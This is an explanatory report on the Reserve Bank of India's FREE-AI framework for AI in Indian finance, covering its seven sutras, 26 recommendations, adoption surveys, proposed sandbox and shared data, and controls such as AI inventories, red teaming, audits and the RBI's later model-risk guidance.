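# FREE-AI: the six pillars and 26 recommendations for AI in Indian finance

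## What FREE-AI is and how its 26 recommendations are arranged

FREE-AI, the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, is a set of proposals for how banks and other financial firms in India should use AI and how the authorities should support and oversee them. A committee of eight wrote it for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, which also regulates banks and many non-bank lenders. The report, which the RBI published on 13 August 2025, has seven guiding principles, called sutras, and 26 recommendations under six pillars: infrastructure, policy, capacity, governance, protection and assurance.

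### Who wrote it, and what force it has

Shaktikanta Das, then the RBI's governor, announced the committee on 6 December 2024 along with the bank's monetary policy decision, according to Informist's *To set up committee to form framework for ethical use of AI* (2024). In its *Statement on Developmental and Regulatory Policies* (2024), the RBI said AI could automate complex work and improve decisions, but also brought risks such as biased algorithms and decisions that are hard to explain. It wanted to address these risks early in AI's adoption.

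On 26 December the RBI named the committee's members, with Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor of computer science at IIT Bombay, as chair. The other seven came from IIT Madras, the government think tank NITI Aayog, the IT ministry, the law firm Trilegal, HDFC Bank, Microsoft India and the RBI's FinTech Department. No member came from a consumer organisation, and the committee lists none among the 19 people and organisations it met.

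The committee's terms of reference, set out in the RBI's *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024), were mostly about risk. The committee was to assess how far AI had spread in finance, review what regulators elsewhere were doing, identify risks and the compliance requirements that should follow, and recommend a framework for responsible adoption. It had six months from its first meeting. After consulting the industry, the committee decided to emphasize innovation as well, and 13 of the 26 recommendations aim to encourage it.

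Being in the report does not make any of the 26 recommendations binding. The RBI's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), the press release published with the report, states only that the committee "has recommended" an approach and that the RBI is placing the report on its website. Many of the recommendations use the word "must", but a bank that ignores one breaks no rule unless the RBI or another regulator with the power to do so has made it a requirement.

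The RBI does not always adopt all of a committee's recommendations. In the December 2024 statement, it described how it had handled an earlier committee's report on interest-rate benchmarks. It had published the report, taken comments and proposed one new benchmark, and was still considering the other recommendations. Its response to FREE-AI has also been partial so far. On 3 December 2026, it issued guidance on managing risks from all kinds of models, including AI. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), the guidance refers to the FREE-AI report, and the RBI said that further AI-specific requirements may follow but gave no timetable.

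### How much AI Indian finance was using in 2025

The committee relied on two industry surveys, run by separate RBI departments in early 2025. Between February and May, the Department of Supervision asked 612 institutions a short set of questions. These institutions together held close to 90% of assets and included banks and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend or invest without a bank licence. Only 127 of them (20.8%) were using or developing AI.

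Small institutions account for most of the gap. None of the smallest urban cooperative banks, broadly those with deposits up to ₹100 crore (1 billion rupees), reported any AI. The share that did was below 10% in the two larger tiers and 27% among 171 non-banking financial companies (NBFCs).

The 20.8% figure gives every institution equal weight, so a tiny cooperative bank counts as much as the largest commercial bank. The share of customers whose bank used AI somewhere was probably much higher. But the RBI counted a firm as an adopter if it had a single AI system in use or under development, and most respondents relied on simple rule-based programs that do not learn, or on moderately complex machine learning.

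Respondents reported 583 applications in all. Customer support made up 15.6% of them, credit underwriting (deciding who gets a loan and on what terms) 13.7%, sales and marketing 11.8%, and cybersecurity 10.6%. The committee described these functions as typically lower-risk, but it later advised treating credit underwriting as high-risk. By that later standard, about one in seven applications already needed the tightest control, while only a third of respondents had any board-level framework for AI.

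The FinTech Department surveyed a smaller group of 76 banks, NBFCs, fintechs and technology companies between January and May, then interviewed the technology or digital chiefs of 55 of them for more detail. Of the 76, 67% were exploring at least one use of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. According to the interviews, most of this work was experimental and narrow, such as chatbots for staff. Firms were reluctant to go further with customers because of sensitive data, possible bias and outputs they could not explain. The department selected its respondents, and the banks and NBFCs among them held over 90% of assets, so the 67% and the 20.8% describe quite different groups.

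As barriers, respondents named:

- a shortage of people with AI skills
- the cost of implementation
- a lack of good data for training models
- too little access to computing power
- legal uncertainty.

Smaller firms wanted a cheap and secure place to experiment. Most firms outside the large banks and NBFCs also wanted quick returns and worried that whatever they bought would soon be obsolete.

Most of them also wanted regulation. The committee reported that 68 FinTech Department respondents, or 85%, saw a need for a regulatory framework, but 68 is 89% of 76 respondents and 85% of 80. In the interviews, firms asked for requirements proportionate to risk and for guidance on issues such as data privacy, bias and the use of outside language models.

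All this describes early 2025, and use has grown since. RBI (2026) noted in June that firms' use of models, including AI models, had expanded significantly. In August the current governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told a banking conference that many banks in the room were already deploying AI (IANS, 2026). The growth seems uneven. Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) reports that deployment drops sharply for end-to-end workflows or high-consequence decisions. The 20.8% figure is probably too low for late 2026, but it is unclear by how much.

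### The seven sutras

"Sutra" is Sanskrit for thread, and the committee meant these principles to run through everything institutions do to build, deploy or govern AI in Indian finance.

- **Trust is the Foundation:** AI should strengthen public trust in the financial system, and trust is not up for negotiation.
- **People First:** humans keep final authority and can override AI, and people should know when they are dealing with it.
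- **Innovation over Restraint:** all other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
- **Fairness and Equity:** outcomes should not discriminate, and AI should help bring more people into the financial system.
- **Accountability:** the firm that deploys an AI system answers for its decisions, however autonomous the system is.
- **Understandable by Design:** developers should build in explainability from the start, and the deploying firm should understand the outcomes.
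- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should withstand failures and attacks, give early warning of trouble and use energy sparingly.

Innovation over Restraint is the easiest sutra to misread, because its title leaves out the condition that other things be equal. Suppose a bank is choosing between two loan models that are equally fair, safe and explainable, and one of them is new and could reach more borrowers. The sutra favours the new one. If the new model is harder to explain, the sutra does not settle the choice. Since a bold use of AI usually carries different risks from a cautious one, the principle will probably decide fewer cases than its title suggests. The committee did not rank the sutras for cases where they conflict, except to insist that trust is non-negotiable.

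### Six pillars, 26 recommendations

The committee said who should act on each recommendation, and whether they should do so in the short or medium term. In the table, "firms" means regulated entities, which are the banks, NBFCs and other financial businesses that the RBI regulates. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an RBI-recognised industry body that sets standards for its members.

| Pillar | No. | Recommendation | Who acts | Term |
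|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1 | Shared financial data infrastructure | Regulators, government | Short |
| Infrastructure | 2 | AI innovation sandbox for building and testing before release | RBI, other financial regulators, IT ministry | Short |
| Infrastructure | 3 | Incentives and funding | RBI, government | Medium |
| Infrastructure | 4 | Indian AI models for finance | Regulators, SROs, industry | Medium |
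| Infrastructure | 5 | AI in digital public infrastructure, such as the UPI payment system | Regulators | Medium |
| Policy | 6 | Review of existing rules; consolidated AI guidance | RBI | Medium |
| Policy | 7 | Lighter compliance for AI that widens financial inclusion | Regulators | Medium |
| Policy | 8 | Graded liability framework | Regulators | Medium |
| Policy | 9 | Standing committee and a dedicated AI institution | Regulators, RBI | Short |
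| Capacity | 10 | Training for boards and staff | Firms | Medium |
| Capacity | 11 | Training for regulators and supervisors | RBI | Medium |
| Capacity | 12 | Sharing of best practices | Industry associations, SROs | Medium |
| Capacity | 13 | Awards for responsible innovation | Regulators, industry | Medium |
| Governance | 14 | Board-approved AI policy | Firms, industry | Medium |
| Governance | 15 | Data governance | Firms | Medium |
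| Governance | 16 | Governance of AI systems from design to retirement | Firms | Medium |
| Governance | 17 | AI checks in product approval | Firms | Medium |
| Protection | 18 | Consumer protection | Firms | Medium |
| Protection | 19 | Cybersecurity | Firms | Medium |
| Protection | 20 | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | Firms | Medium |
| Protection | 21 | Business continuity plans for AI failures | Firms | Medium |
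| Protection | 22 | AI incident reporting | Firms, regulators | Medium |
| Assurance | 23 | AI inventory in each firm; sector-wide repository | Regulators, firms | Short |
| Assurance | 24 | AI audits | Supervisors, firms | Medium |
| Assurance | 25 | Public disclosures | Firms, regulators | Short |
| Assurance | 26 | Compliance toolkit | Regulators, industry | Medium |

The committee calls the first three pillars the innovation enablement framework and the last three the risk mitigation framework. Each contains 13 recommendations. Firms have a part in only one of the innovation recommendations, which covers training their own boards and staff. The others broadly involve things for the authorities and industry bodies to build. Firms have a part in 12 of the risk recommendations, where their role is mainly to control the AI they run.

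Summaries of the report sometimes group the recommendations differently. *RBI framework* (Sethi, 2025), an article for the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, puts the sandbox under the policy pillar and product approval under the assurance pillar. The table follows the committee's grouping.

Five recommendations (1, 2, 9, 23 and 25) are short term and the other 21 are medium term, but the committee did not define either period. It thought the RBI could get the sandbox, a short-term item, running "within the next year", and it suggested two to three years for firms to build AI expertise on their boards, which is part of a medium-term item. If those timelines are typical, the short-term work was due by about August 2026 and much of the rest falls in 2027 or 2028.

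The order is awkward in at least one place, because a firm following the timetable literally would have to assign risk levels to its AI systems before its board had agreed on those levels. The firm's AI inventory, a register of the AI systems it uses, is due in the short term and has to show a risk level for every system. Those levels are supposed to come from the firm's board-approved AI policy, which is only due in the medium term.

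### Extending existing rules instead of writing an AI law

The RBI committee looked at how other jurisdictions regulate AI. The European Union has one law covering AI in every sector. China has separate rules for particular kinds of AI, such as generative models. The United States, Britain and Singapore have mostly let each sector's regulator decide whether existing rules are enough. The committee wrote that experts think a single law makes regulation more consistent but less flexible, because it may not fit every sector or keep up with the technology.

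The committee offers little further argument against an AI law, and its preference for extending existing rules rests more on what it found in India. The RBI writes its rules without reference to any particular technology, so a duty to treat customers fairly applies whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. For example, under the digital lending guidelines, a firm that judges a borrower's creditworthiness from facts such as age, income and occupation must do so in a way that auditors can check. The committee concluded that the RBI could apply this requirement to AI credit models too.

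It then went through seven existing sets of RBI rules and suggested where AI provisions could go. Some examples:

- The 2015 circular on customer service could require banks to make customers aware when they are interacting with AI, and to give them a way to contest its decisions.
- The 2016 cybersecurity framework could cover attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with a model's training data.
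- The 2022 digital lending guidelines could require lenders to disclose their use of AI in credit assessments, and to audit for bias.
- The 2024 directions on fraud could call for regular tests of fraud-detection models for accuracy and bias.

This route is practical because the RBI can amend its own directions without waiting for Parliament, and firms already have staff who comply with them. But a bank would find its AI duties spread over seven or more documents. Partly for this reason, the committee suggested in Recommendation 6 that the RBI issue consolidated guidance as a single point of reference.

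Because the committee relied on existing rules, it also had to decide which of them apply to AI from outside suppliers. If a bank uses a supplier's model within its own operations, such as a licensed credit-scoring model that it runs in its own loan system, that is not outsourcing, and the bank's internal governance and risk policies apply. It is outsourcing if the bank hands a service to another company that uses AI to deliver it, such as a call centre that answers customers with a chatbot.

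The bank is responsible in both cases. For the call centre, the committee found that outsourcing agreements did not explicitly cover AI risks, and suggested clauses on algorithmic bias and on disclosure of AI use by vendors and their subcontractors. With the licensed model, the bank has to vouch for a model whose workings it may not be able to inspect. Under the RBI's December 2026 guidance, firms should arrange independent validation of an outside model even if the provider has supplied its own validation, EconoTimes reported.

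Some arrangements are hard to classify. If the supplier runs the scoring model on its own servers and returns scores for the loan applications the bank sends, the bank is arguably both using a model and buying a service. The committee offered no test for such cases, so a bank could not tell from the report alone whether the outsourcing rules apply.

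## Shared data, computing power, a sandbox and Indian models

Recommendations 1 to 5 and 9 to 13 are mostly meant to give the whole sector the data, computing power and skills that firms told the RBI they lacked. In May 2026 the RBI's FinTech Department was still assessing the committee's proposals, according to the RBI's *Annual Report* (2026). Some of the RBI's other projects already do part of what the committee wanted.

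### A common pool of data

Indian financial data is spread across institutions, registries and platforms, often in incompatible formats. A large bank can train a model on its own customers' records, but a small one has too few and has to spend a lot of time cleaning any outside data it finds. The RBI committee proposed in Recommendation 1 a publicly governed store of financial data that firms of any size could use to build AI. The store would enforce common formats, descriptions and validation checks.

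One lender might record how many days a payment is overdue, while another records only whether the borrower was more than 90 days late. A model cannot learn properly from both sets of records until someone converts them to one definition. With a common data pool, that conversion would happen once instead of at every firm that wants the data.

The committee suggested linking the pool to AIKosh, the government's dataset platform, so that developers could combine financial data with data from other fields. AIKosh is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. It opened in beta in March 2025 and had more than 870 datasets and about 6,000 registered users by the time the committee reported.

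To protect customers, the committee called for anonymisation, aggregation and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while limiting what they can learn about any individual. In federated learning, for example, each bank trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model, so the raw records never leave the bank. Deleting names from pooled records would not be enough because, as the committee warned elsewhere in its report, harmless-looking details can reveal sensitive information in combination. If a village has one pharmacist, a loan record showing occupation and village identifies the borrower. Making those details less specific protects the pharmacist but makes the data less useful for judging loans, and the committee did not say how to balance the two.

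Regulators, industry and academics would govern the pool through a neutral body. The committee did not say whether anyone would have to contribute data. This seems like a serious gap, because the large banks have the most valuable records and the least to gain from sharing them.

The committee also raised the possibility of requiring anyone who trains a model on public data to release that model as open source. This would stop firms from turning a public resource into a private product. But a bank might then avoid combining the public data with its own, since competitors could copy the resulting model. Publishing a fraud-detection model could also help fraudsters evade it.

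The RBI already has a system for sharing data about individual borrowers. The Unified Lending Interface (ULI), a project of its subsidiary the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, lets lenders draw on many sources, such as digital land records, through one platform. The RBI reported that ULI had 117 lenders and 134 data services by 31 March 2026. ULI helps a lender decide on a particular loan, but does not give developers a large dataset for training models. The FinTech Department's goals for 2026-27 include expanding ULI, but not building a shared training dataset.

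### The AI innovation sandbox

Recommendation 2 is for a shared environment in which firms can build and test AI before releasing it. Banks, other regulated entities, fintechs and technology suppliers could all apply. Take a start-up that wants to build a model for spotting forged documents in loan applications:

1. The start-up shows that its project has a use in finance, and accepts a time limit and security rules.
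2. It gets computing power, good-quality data and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt.
3. It builds and refines its model. Supervisors and financial institutions can examine how the model behaves, including how often it rejects genuine documents.
4. It leaves under exit criteria, which the committee wanted to be clear but did not draft.

The proposal does not make completing the sandbox equivalent to regulatory approval. A bank that bought a model tested there would still have to run its own checks.

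The RBI has operated a different scheme, the regulatory sandbox, since 2019.

| | AI innovation sandbox (proposed) | Regulatory sandbox (existing) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Building and testing AI before release | Live trials with real users |
| Main benefit to the firm | Computing power, models and data | A controlled trial under relaxed rules |
| Rules | All continue to apply | The RBI can relax some |
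| Afterwards | Exit criteria not yet written | Regulated entities may adopt the product if it meets the applicable rules |

A firm could develop its model in the AI sandbox and then try it on customers in the regulatory sandbox. The RBI has said that the regulatory sandbox now accepts applications at any time for any product or service within the RBI's remit. But of 134 applications up to March 2026, the RBI shortlisted only 37 for testing, and 21 of those finished successfully. An AI sandbox would need to admit far more firms to make much difference to the hundreds of small lenders without AI. That may be feasible, since the RBI would not have to negotiate exemptions or protect live customers.

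The committee pointed to schemes in Hong Kong and Britain. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's sandbox, launched in 2024, gives banks technical help and targeted feedback from supervisors while they pilot generative AI. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority offers financial firms a "Supercharged Sandbox" with extra computing power and richer datasets. The Indian proposal is closer to the British one. It would let supervisors look at the models but does not promise feedback from them. A small firm might value that feedback as much as the computing power.

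The RBI could run the sandbox itself or through a subsidiary. It was due by August 2026 on the committee's timetable, but in May 2026 the RBI's goal for the year to March 2027 was only to "initiate steps" for developing it. There is no public record of a launch up to early December. IANS's *India shaping next chapter of digital financial journey* (2026) names several launches at the Global Fintech Fest in September but no AI sandbox, though its list is incomplete.

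Firms might have to wait even after a sandbox is announced. The RBI announced one for digital currency and tokenised assets in October 2025, but seven months later a framework for testing products in it was still among the goals for the coming year.

### Computing power for small lenders

The committee worried that AI would become concentrated in large institutions. In Recommendation 3 and the text around it, it proposed "landing zones", shared computing facilities where smaller firms could pay per use. A cooperative bank that retrains a fraud model once a month could pay for a few hours of computing instead of buying servers that stand idle the rest of the time. The operator would have to keep each bank's data isolated, monitor security continuously and agree with the banks on who is responsible for what. The RBI, the rural development bank NABARD or the umbrella bodies of cooperative banks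 could run the facilities. At first, the facilities could use the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. The mission had made more than 34,000 available by mid-2025.

The committee also wanted incentives, such as payments to lenders whose AI brings in customers who have never had credit. Because these payments would be based on loans made, a lender could earn them by lending to people who cannot repay.

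To pay for shared infrastructure and innovation, the committee suggested that the RBI consider a fund of ₹5,000 crore, plus ₹1,000 crore a year for five years:

₹5,000 crore + (5 × ₹1,000 crore) = ₹10,000 crore, or 100 billion rupees.

The full amount is about 96% of the ₹10,372 crore for the whole IndiaAI Mission, which serves every sector of the economy. Computer Weekly's *Reserve Bank of India proposes framework for AI adoption* put the proposed fund at $575 million, which corresponds to the initial ₹5,000 crore. At the same exchange rate, the full amount would be about $1.15 billion.

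The sums are only suggestions. The committee wrote that the RBI "may consider" them, called the initial amount indicative and made the yearly amounts subject to review. The recommendation itself mentions a fund but no figure. The committee did not divide the money between data, computing, research labs and support for start-ups. It wanted some of the computing investment to go to quantum machines, to make it "future-proof". This is hard to reconcile with its own statement that combining AI and quantum computing is at an early stage of exploration. Small lenders would probably benefit more from ordinary GPUs.

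The FinTech Department's goals for 2026-27 do not include a fund. IFTAS, an RBI subsidiary, runs a shared cloud for the financial sector, which is in beta. The committee had named IFTAS's cloud service as a model for the landing zones. Nine entities had joined the shared cloud by the time of the RBI's *Annual Report*, and IFTAS was working on the first full phase. The services planned for the two phases include basic computing and storage, but the RBI does not mention GPUs or other computing specifically for AI.

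### Does Indian finance need its own models?

Early in its report, the committee treated this as an open question, but by Recommendation 4 it considered only how to develop and maintain such models. It based its case for them on language, local rules and control, and offered no test results comparing them with general models.

General models learn mostly from English and Western text, so they may work poorly for a customer who speaks only Marathi. The committee hoped that Indian models would let people use financial services by voice in every Indian language. It also expected a model trained on Indian financial law, regulators' documents and real cases to give more precise answers. A domestic model would also make Indian firms less dependent on foreign suppliers and infrastructure. RBI subsidiaries or industry bodies could build base models for others to adapt, or firms could build them and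 release them as a public good.

A cheaper option is a small model for one combination of language, task and domain. The committee's example is a model that answers common questions about credit risk, in Marathi, for small and medium-sized businesses. A shop owner could ask it why a lender wants last year's tax returns. The model would not need to write software or handle Hindi, so it could be small and relatively quick to train. But covering ten languages, five tasks and four domains this way would take 200 models, and someone would have to test and update them all. The approach seems much better suited to a few neglected combinations than to the whole sector.

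General models have become far more capable since the committee reported, and much cheaper for a given level of performance. This most weakens the argument based on local rules. A bank can give a general model the relevant regulations along with each question (retrieval-augmented generation) and replace the documents when the rules change. A specially trained model can go out of date. In November 2025, the RBI repealed 9,445 circulars when it consolidated its rules into 244 master directions. The substance of the rules stayed the same, but a model trained on the old circulars in the summer of 2025 could have been citing repealed documents by December.

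The language argument is stronger, but how much stronger depends on evidence the committee did not have. A model that writes good Marathi may still misinterpret a farmer speaking it over a poor phone line. A shared set of test questions, recorded from real customers in many languages, would cost much less than a foundation model and would show where general models perform poorly.

Better foreign models don't reduce the worry about control, and may increase it if banks come to rely on them more. But India has ways to reduce the risk without training a large model from scratch. A bank can adapt an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on its own servers, so the foreign developer cannot cut off access. The committee cited a Stanford report that found the performance gap between open and closed models had narrowed from 8% to 1.7%. The bank might still know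 little about how the developer trained the model.

There is a reasonable case for Indian speech models, small models in neglected languages and some domestic fallback. The case for building a large model for finance from scratch is much weaker than it looked in 2025.

By mid-2025 the IndiaAI Mission had chosen four start-ups from 506 proposals to build Indian foundation models, none specific to finance. The RBI plans an AI platform with its own large and small language models, but the platform is meant for central-banking work, not as a public good for lenders.

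The RBI already offers banks a shared Indian model of a different kind, MuleHunter.ai, from the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub. It estimates the probability that a bank account is a "mule", meaning criminals use it to move stolen money. Each bank then investigates and decides what to do. *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (Mirza, 2026) reports that 26 banks were using it by March 2026, with four more to follow, and that the RBI discussed wider adoption with bank heads in July. MuleHunter fits Recommendation 4 fairly well, since the committee did not limit the recommendation to language models. But the RBI had planned to expand MuleHunter before the committee reported, so it is not a result of the recommendation.

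### AI in public payment and identity systems

India's digital public infrastructure includes the Aadhaar identity scheme, the UPI payment system and account aggregators, which pass a customer's financial data between institutions with the customer's consent. In Recommendation 5, the committee asked regulators to create a framework for adding AI to such systems. It imagined people making payments by speaking in their own language, lenders tailoring credit to informal workers and AI detecting fraud in real time. It did not say what the framework should contain. One obvious question is who bears the loss if a voice payment system records 500 rupees as 5,000.

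Fraud detection is the most advanced of these. The RBI's Digital Payment Intelligence Platform is planned in two phases. The first is a registry of suspicious and fraudulent transactions that banks report, and seven banks had joined a pilot by March 2026. In the second, an AI model would give banks a real-time risk score for each transaction, and the banks would decide how to respond. FinTech BizNews' *Development Of AI, ML Based Risk-Scoring Platform To Be Over By ’26-27* (2026) seems to describe the same system. If so, it is due to be completed in the year to March 2027.

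RBI Governor Malhotra said in August 2026 that AI could help banks assess borrowers who have no formal credit history, IANS reported. Open Magazine's *India Must Shape AI, Not Let AI Shape Banking, Says RBI Governor* (2026) says that in the same speech he presented UPI and Aadhaar as a base on which India could build AI for banking.

### Advice, training and prizes

Recommendation 9 would create two bodies. One is a standing committee of RBI staff, outside experts and industry representatives that would advise the RBI on AI and check whether the RBI's rules still fit the technology. The FREE-AI committee called this body permanent but gave it an initial term of five years and a sunset clause. The other is an institution for the financial sector, linked to the national AI Safety Institute, that would monitor risks and set standards and audit benchmarks. In mid-2025 the government was still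 planning how to start running the national institute, so the financial-sector institution might have had little to link to.

Neither body appears in the FinTech Department's goals for 2026-27, although both are short-term items. Since October 2025, the RBI has had an outside advisory group and an internal cell for reviewing its regulations. These could take on part of the standing committee's work, but they deal with regulation in general.

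Under Recommendation 10, firms would train everyone who uses AI, from the board down. The committee distinguished IT skills from expertise in AI governance. A director with an IT background might ask whether a new credit model will run reliably, while one who understands AI would also ask whether it is less accurate for first-time borrowers. Because few people have this expertise, the committee gave boards two to three years to acquire it. In the meantime, firms could invite outside experts to advise them.

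Supervisors also need training. In Recommendation 11, the committee suggested that the RBI consider an AI institute to provide it, along with courses for industry and research. The committee did not explain how this institute would relate to the sector institution in Recommendation 9. Two new bodies drawing on the same few experts could easily hinder each other.

In Recommendation 12, the committee asks industry bodies to set up a voluntary exchange of experience, including failures. Banks may be reluctant to tell competitors about a failed model. The RBI holds regular meetings with fintechs, and ReBIT, its technology subsidiary, published a handbook on AI and machine learning in September 2025. These spread knowledge, but the committee wanted industry to lead.

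For Recommendation 13, the committee suggested an annual "AI in Finance Award", challenge grants and prizes, partly to give start-ups more visibility. The RBI already runs a global hackathon, HaRBInger. Its fourth edition, which opened in October 2025, drew 496 proposals on digital identity checks, offline digital currency and trust in banking. AI was not a separate category. The RBI plans a fifth edition in 2026-27.

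## Controls inside banks: AI policies, inventories, tests and audits

Few of the firms that used AI in early 2025 were watching it closely. Among the 127 AI users in the RBI survey of supervised institutions:

- 21% monitored for model drift, a fall in accuracy because the data or the relationships in it have changed
- 18% kept audit logs
- 15% used tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a result
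- 14% ran regular audits.

About 37% retrained their models periodically, so at least 16% were retraining without monitoring for drift. About 35% checked for bias, but only during development. A third of respondents had a board-level framework, and these were mainly large banks.

The committee proposed controls for each stage of an AI system's life in Recommendations 14 to 17, 19 to 21, 23 and 24. It put many of the specifics in the explanatory text, so a regulator could adopt a recommendation in full and still leave out details such as how often firms should test.

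| Recommendation | In the numbered recommendation | Only in the explanatory text |
|---|---|---|
| 14. AI policy | Accountability, risk appetite, safeguards; template for small firms | Low, medium and high risk classes |
| 15. Data | Controls from collection to deletion; compliance with data protection law | Data should be representative and ethically sourced |
| 16. AI systems | Documentation, validation, drift monitoring; human oversight of autonomous AI | Firm defines which tasks AI may do alone |
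| 17. Product approval | AI-specific risk evaluation | Evaluators independent of developers |
| 19. Cybersecurity | Finding and addressing AI security risks | Instant shutdown if there is a risk of significant harm |
| 20. Red teaming | Frequency in proportion to risk | At least twice a year for medium and high risk |
| 21. Continuity | Fallbacks and drills | Human check of, for example, 1% of decisions |
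| 23. Inventory | Models, uses, target groups, dependencies, risks, complaints; half-yearly updates | Whether the firm changed a system after complaints |
| 24. Audit | Data, model and outputs; outside auditors for high-risk or complex uses | Check that the firm can stop the system |

### From board policy to launch

Suppose an NBFC is building a model to score personal loan applicants and expects to make 50,000 decisions a month with it. Its board would first adopt an AI policy that sorts uses by risk. The committee's suggested scale rates internal tools such as document summarisers as low risk, chatbots and fraud-detection systems that give preliminary assistance as medium risk, and credit underwriting, which would include this model, as high risk.

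But the scale is only indicative, so a board could rate the model medium-risk. The lender would still have to red-team it twice a year, but would have less reason to pay for an outside audit. It could justify the medium rating by citing the committee's earlier description of underwriting as typically lower-risk. That description may reflect the survey's underwriting category, which included software for reading loan documents as well as scoring models. A high rating makes more sense for a scoring model, since an error can deny someone credit or leave them with a loan they cannot repay.

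The next controls cover data. Suppose the lender's past borrowers are mostly salaried workers in cities. A model trained on their records could misjudge a shopkeeper in a small town, so the lender would have to find more representative data or restrict the model to people like its existing customers. It would also have to check that customers' consent covers this use of their data, and decide when to delete the records. Most firms in the 2025 survey had no system for tracing where their data came from and how it had changed, so they would struggle to show an auditor that they had done any of this.

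A team independent of the developers would then evaluate the model. The committee's list of checks includes testing it on past cases, sampling its outputs at random and excluding sensitive attributes, which would presumably include religion. Even then, a postcode can act as a proxy for religion, and a lender that keeps no record of applicants' religion cannot easily measure whether the model treats one group worse. The committee also wanted firms to evaluate bias, but did not explain how they should do so without this information.

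After approval, the lender would record the model in its AI inventory, along with the model's purpose, target customers, suppliers, data sources, risk level and any complaints. It would update the entry at least every six months and have it ready for supervisors. Under the committee's timetable, the inventory comes before the AI policy, so an early entry would need a provisional risk rating.

Regulators would also keep a sector-wide repository of aggregate, anonymised information. If fifty lenders had bought the same scoring model, a single flaw in it might exclude the same applicants at all fifty. Regulators could use the repository to spot this risk, which they could not see in any one lender's inventory.

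### Red teaming, monitoring and fallback

To red-team the credit model, testers might move money in and out of an account to inflate an applicant's apparent income, or try to extract other customers' details. Besides the half-yearly exercises, the committee wanted red teaming before major updates and after the firm discovers a vulnerability. A low-risk tool would normally need red teaming only before launch. Recommendation 19 covers overlapping security work, in which the lender would look for ways to tamper with the model or its training data, both before and after launch.

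A model that is secure against attack can still become inaccurate without anyone noticing. If a large local employer closes, a model trained on data from years of steady employment will keep producing scores on time, but more and more of them will be wrong. Ordinary continuity plans deal with server outages and can miss this kind of failure, so the committee wanted firms to monitor performance continuously, run drills that simulate drift and have a fallback ready.

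A lender making 50,000 decisions a month could hardly fall back on a few loan officers, who would have to decide about 2,000 applications every working day. An older, simpler scoring model is a more realistic fallback, provided the lender keeps it working.

To catch silent failures, the committee suggested that people check a sample of decisions, for example 1%. For this lender, that means 500 a month. Suppose the share of wrong decisions rises from 2% to 5%:

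- before: 500 × 2% = 10 errors expected in the sample
- after: 500 × 5% = 25 errors expected in the sample.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump, so the lender would probably notice.

The same check is nearly useless for small groups. A group that makes up 2% of applicants accounts for about 10 of the 500 checks, so the same rise in its error rate lifts the expected number of errors found from 0.2 to 0.5. Even at the higher rate, reviewers would find no errors in about 60% of months. If the lender checked 200 of the group's 1,000 decisions instead, the same rise would lift the expected number from 4 to 10. This would take 190 more checks. The committee did not suggest sampling small groups more heavily, although its example of a silent failure was a biased model that keeps denying service to one segment.

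The arithmetic also depends on reviewers recognising the errors they see. They can tell when the model used the wrong income or broke the lending policy, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender will never find that out if nobody makes the loan.

### Audits and a testing toolkit

Under Recommendation 24, auditors would examine the data, then the model's design and resistance to manipulation, and finally whether its decisions are fair, consistent and explainable. High-risk or complex uses should have outside audits. The explanatory text is less firm, stating that such audits "can provide necessary assurance" if the risk is particularly high or the firm lacks expertise. The committee set no interval for audits, but recommended that the audit framework be reviewed at least every two years.

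The committee wanted auditors to certify that the data is unbiased, which is unrealistic. A lender's repayment records, for example, cover only the people it chose to lend to. An auditor could more usefully report which groups are missing from the data and how accurate the model is for the others.

Recommendation 26 proposes a toolkit for testing qualities such as accuracy, fairness and transparency, which would give small lenders some help. An industry body would maintain it, and firms could choose whether to use it. They would remain responsible for their models even if the test results were good. The toolkit would probably be more useful with agreed thresholds, because without them two lenders could find the same five-point gap in approval rates and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was acceptable.

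### AI that acts on its own

Suppose the lender later wants its system to collect documents, approve loans and pay out the money without a loan officer. The committee would class this as high-risk. Under Recommendation 16, the lender would need strong governance before launch, including human oversight. It would also have to define which tasks the AI can do alone, write testing protocols and operating procedures, and make sure customers understand the consequences before they use the system. The committee allowed exceptions to human oversight for routine or low-risk tasks, but the lender would be liable for whatever the system does.

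"Human oversight" could mean that a loan officer approves every payment, or that someone watches a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong. The committee did not choose between these two arrangements. The first would cancel much of what automation saves, and the second works only if the person notices the problem in time.

### What the RBI has adopted

Recommendation 6 calls for regulators to review their existing rules periodically, write an AI policy framework based on the seven sutras, and provide consolidated AI guidance. So far the RBI has instead produced guidance on model risk in general, with a part on AI.

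RBI published the first draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, in August 2024, before the committee existed. It covered only models for credit decisions. A new draft in June 2026, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, extended the principles to all models. RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December.

The RBI also moved from requirements to guidance. In the 2024 draft, it cited its statutory powers and set out what firms "shall" do. The June 2026 draft uses "should", and the RBI's binding Directions prevail wherever the two conflict. The December text is still guidance, according to EconoTimes, and replaces a chapter of a 2002 guidance note. A lender therefore does not appear to break a rule merely by ignoring the text, but supervisors may still use it as a benchmark when they judge a firm's risk management.

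| | FREE-AI committee | RBI's June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems | All models, even a spreadsheet that sets loan rates |
| Board's role | Approves the AI policy | Approves the model-risk framework; its risk committee approves each high-risk model |
| Risk levels | Based on customer impact, criticality and potential harm | Based on materiality and complexity, plus autonomy for AI; reviewed at least yearly |
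| Inventory | Half-yearly updates; includes complaints | Up to date at all times; retired models stay for at least ten years; no complaints field |
| Red teaming | At least twice a year for medium and high risk | Red teaming or equivalent, particularly for generative and customer-facing models; no frequency |
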